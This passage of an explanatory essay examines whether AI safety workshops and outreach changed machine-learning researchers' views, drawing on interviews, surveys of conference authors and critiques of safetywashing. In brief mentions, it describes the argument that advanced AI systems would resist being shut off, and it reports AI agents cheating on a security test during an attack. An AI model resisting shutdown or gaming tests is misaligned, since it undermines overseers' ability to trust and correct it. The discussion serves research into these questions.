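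Gates asked the researchers about two arguments: that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. The researchers were divided on both. Some expected normal development to solve the problem, or testing to catch it before release.

Of the 55 people whose answers about working on alignment were recorded, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or an incentive. This supports the 2022 safety workshop's strategy of recruiting researchers by offering them familiar problems and prize money.

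Five to six months later, Gates emailed the participants two yes-or-no questions, reproduced in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*: "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?" Fifty-one percent reported a lasting effect and 15 percent a new action. Because 95 percent of participants replied, missing responses probably did not distort these figures much.

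Better reasons for caution are that Gates had no comparison group and that people who enjoyed a long conversation may well have politely told the interviewer that it mattered. A lasting effect could also mean that someone became more confident the arguments were wrong. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the NeurIPS and ICML researchers accepted the invitation, which favoured sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the payment. But the invitation did not mention AI safety, so it did not appeal directly to people already worried about it. The AI Safety Field-Building Hub supported the project, and funders of this kind of outreach have an interest in hearing that it works.

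Even if the answers are accurate, a workshop would probably change the work of only a few people. Suppose 100 preference-tuning researchers attend one and half of them have a conversation as effective as Gates's interviews. At a rate of 15 percent, seven or eight of those 50 would do something new at work, which could be anything from reading a few papers to starting a research project.

Reading a short passage seems to change researchers' views less. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article on AI misuse that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements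 before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the change was not statistically significant.

Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The contrast with the interviews is still plausible, because a researcher in an interview can raise an objection and get an answer, which someone reading a passage for under five minutes can't do. A talk followed by a poster session probably falls in between.

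Organizers have published little that would narrow this range. FAR.AI's page for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists aims and speakers but includes no feedback from participants. The Center for AI Safety estimated the benefit of its 2022 workshop using guesses about later careers. Both organizations need money and participants for future events, so any favourable survey they published would also need careful reading.

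Surveys before and after an event also need a comparison group, because the audience is rarely typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, audience members put the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment by AI at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. Someone who surveyed the Harvard audience only afterwards might have concluded that the speakers had caused concern that was already there.

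### What authors at these conferences believe

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In August 2022, four months before the safety workshop and the release of ChatGPT, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported early results from a survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. The October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), added ICLR and three other venues.

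In 2023, 1,321 survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Their median answer was 5 percent. The mean was much higher because some gave very high probabilities. Other respondents answered slightly different versions of the question, and the median for each version was 5 or 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

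AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer on extinction or severe disempowerment was 10 percent and the mean 18 percent, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report. The mean was barely higher than in 2023, when one version of the question already had a median of 10 percent.

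In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a site for research manuscripts, and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that only 3 percent of answers concerned existential risk and another 4 percent concerned alignment and control. The most common concern was malicious use, at 11 percent.

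The table compares these surveys. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | – | Median risk of at least 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 4,260 | 4% to 8% | 3% worried most about existential risk |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | About 10% | Median risk of 10% |
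| Field, published 2025 | 111 | About 10% | 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The response rate for the arXiv survey depends on what counts as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent, which matches the share of people who started it (7,595 people). AI Impacts gives 4 percent, which is close to the share whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed.

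The two groups also disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that its invitations did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent.

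That reply deals fairly well with the concern that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. The main results are also compatible with each other, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

### Why these opinions can't be credited to workshops

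Researchers were already concerned about extreme outcomes before the recent safety workshops. AI Impacts reports that the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject still answered 5 percent, so researchers can reach such a number without much contact with the safety community.

A workshop is also too small to visibly affect a survey of a whole conference. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors in 2023. If 100 of them had attended a safety workshop and each had raised their estimate of extinction risk by 20 percentage points, a very large effect, the average for all 20,000 would have risen by 0.1 points. At a response rate of 15 percent, only about 15 of the 100 would have answered.

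A flat median doesn't show that workshops had no effect, because a few people could have changed their careers completely without moving it. To detect such changes, a survey would have to record which events people attended and question the same people more than once.

Surveys of familiarity with safety arguments are somewhat more informative, because workshops are supposed to teach those arguments. In Field's survey, 47 percent of respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, 23 percent did, and for instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals, 21 percent did.

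Familiarity with the word "alignment" may well have grown since Gates's interviews, in which only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, 67 percent knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The size of the increase is uncertain because the samples and questions differ, and Field's sample included safety researchers from a fellowship programme. Many people could also have picked up the word from preference tuning, and far fewer knew about instrumental convergence, which is central to the case for catastrophic risk.

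People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. It is just as plausible that people who are already worried read more about the subject. Safety researchers in the sample also tended to be both knowledgeable and concerned, which could account for part of the correlation.

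### Other reasons to change direction

Self-selection is the simplest rival explanation. People who were already turning towards safety may have signed up for these workshops, and might have worked on it anyway. A workshop could still have helped them without persuading them, for example by introducing them to a coauthor.

Researchers' jobs probably influence what they study more than a one-day workshop does. A researcher whose employer moved them to post-training after ChatGPT could start publishing on preference tuning, and call it alignment, without changing their beliefs. Companies also hired people for safety work in the stricter sense, as Anthropic did with Samuel Bowman.

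Grants can redirect research too, especially for doctoral students, who need several years of support. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships for Usman Anwar and Stephen Casper are examples. But funders choose people whose plans they like, so a student's interest may come before the grant, just as it may come before a workshop. Dates could help separate these explanations. If a student's first paper on reward hacking appeared before both the grant and the workshop, neither could have started the student's interest.

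The behavior of AI models has also given researchers reasons to worry. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a security test, mainly to learn how the test worked and cheat on it, Smartmania reports. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The resulting argument reached many people outside the field, according to the L.A. Times. These events could explain why someone became concerned that autumn, whether or not they had attended a workshop.

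Recent polls are therefore especially hard to interpret. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Thirty percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and the poll came only weeks after Coxon's resignation.

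Some researchers were already concerned about self-improving AI a year earlier. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers chose people from leading companies and academics who had published on the subject, so these views may not be typical of conference authors. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers, perhaps because of what each group saw at work, or because people with different views chose different workplaces.

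### Safetywashing and the narrowing of safety

Some critics think that researchers have changed their labels more than their work. Roytburg and Miller mention critics who call it "safetywashing" to use benchmarks and adversarial tests as stand-ins for ethical standards. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made a related criticism after comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. More capable models scored better on many of the benchmarks, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The paper's coauthors included Dan Hendrycks, who had organized the 2022 safety workshop, so the criticism came partly from within the catastrophic-risk community.

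If a new preference-tuning method makes a chatbot more helpful, its inventors can describe the chatbot as better aligned and submit the work to an alignment workshop. Someone counting papers would then count them as new safety researchers, although they had changed only how they described their work.

Defenders can reply that a result may be useful for both purposes. A model that understands instructions better is less likely to do harm by mistake, and Christiano thinks basic methods have to come before harder ones. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't support the claim that workshops changed anyone's mind, because a researcher can do useful work of this kind without thinking about catastrophe.

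Another criticism is that organized recruitment has narrowed what counts as safety. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) describes a community that grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk. In their account, its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Newcomers who enter through these channels may learn the community's view of which risks deserve attention along with the technical methods. O’Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that AI safety has favoured speculative, long-term risks over immediate ones that affect some people more than others.

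Workshop programmes are only partly consistent with this. SoLaR's organizers, several of whom worked on safety, accepted more papers on bias and fairness than on any other subject. AI Impacts also defends forecasting, arguing that governments already act on guesses about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate a technology, so it is better to ask researchers openly what they expect. That justifies asking about extinction, but it doesn't show how much of the field's money and attention the subject should get.

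Critics of safetywashing think the safety label covers too much, while Ahmed and colleagues think the field's priorities are too narrow. The 2022 safety workshop gives some support to both views, because most of its posters were conventional and it had separate prizes for discussing catastrophic risk.
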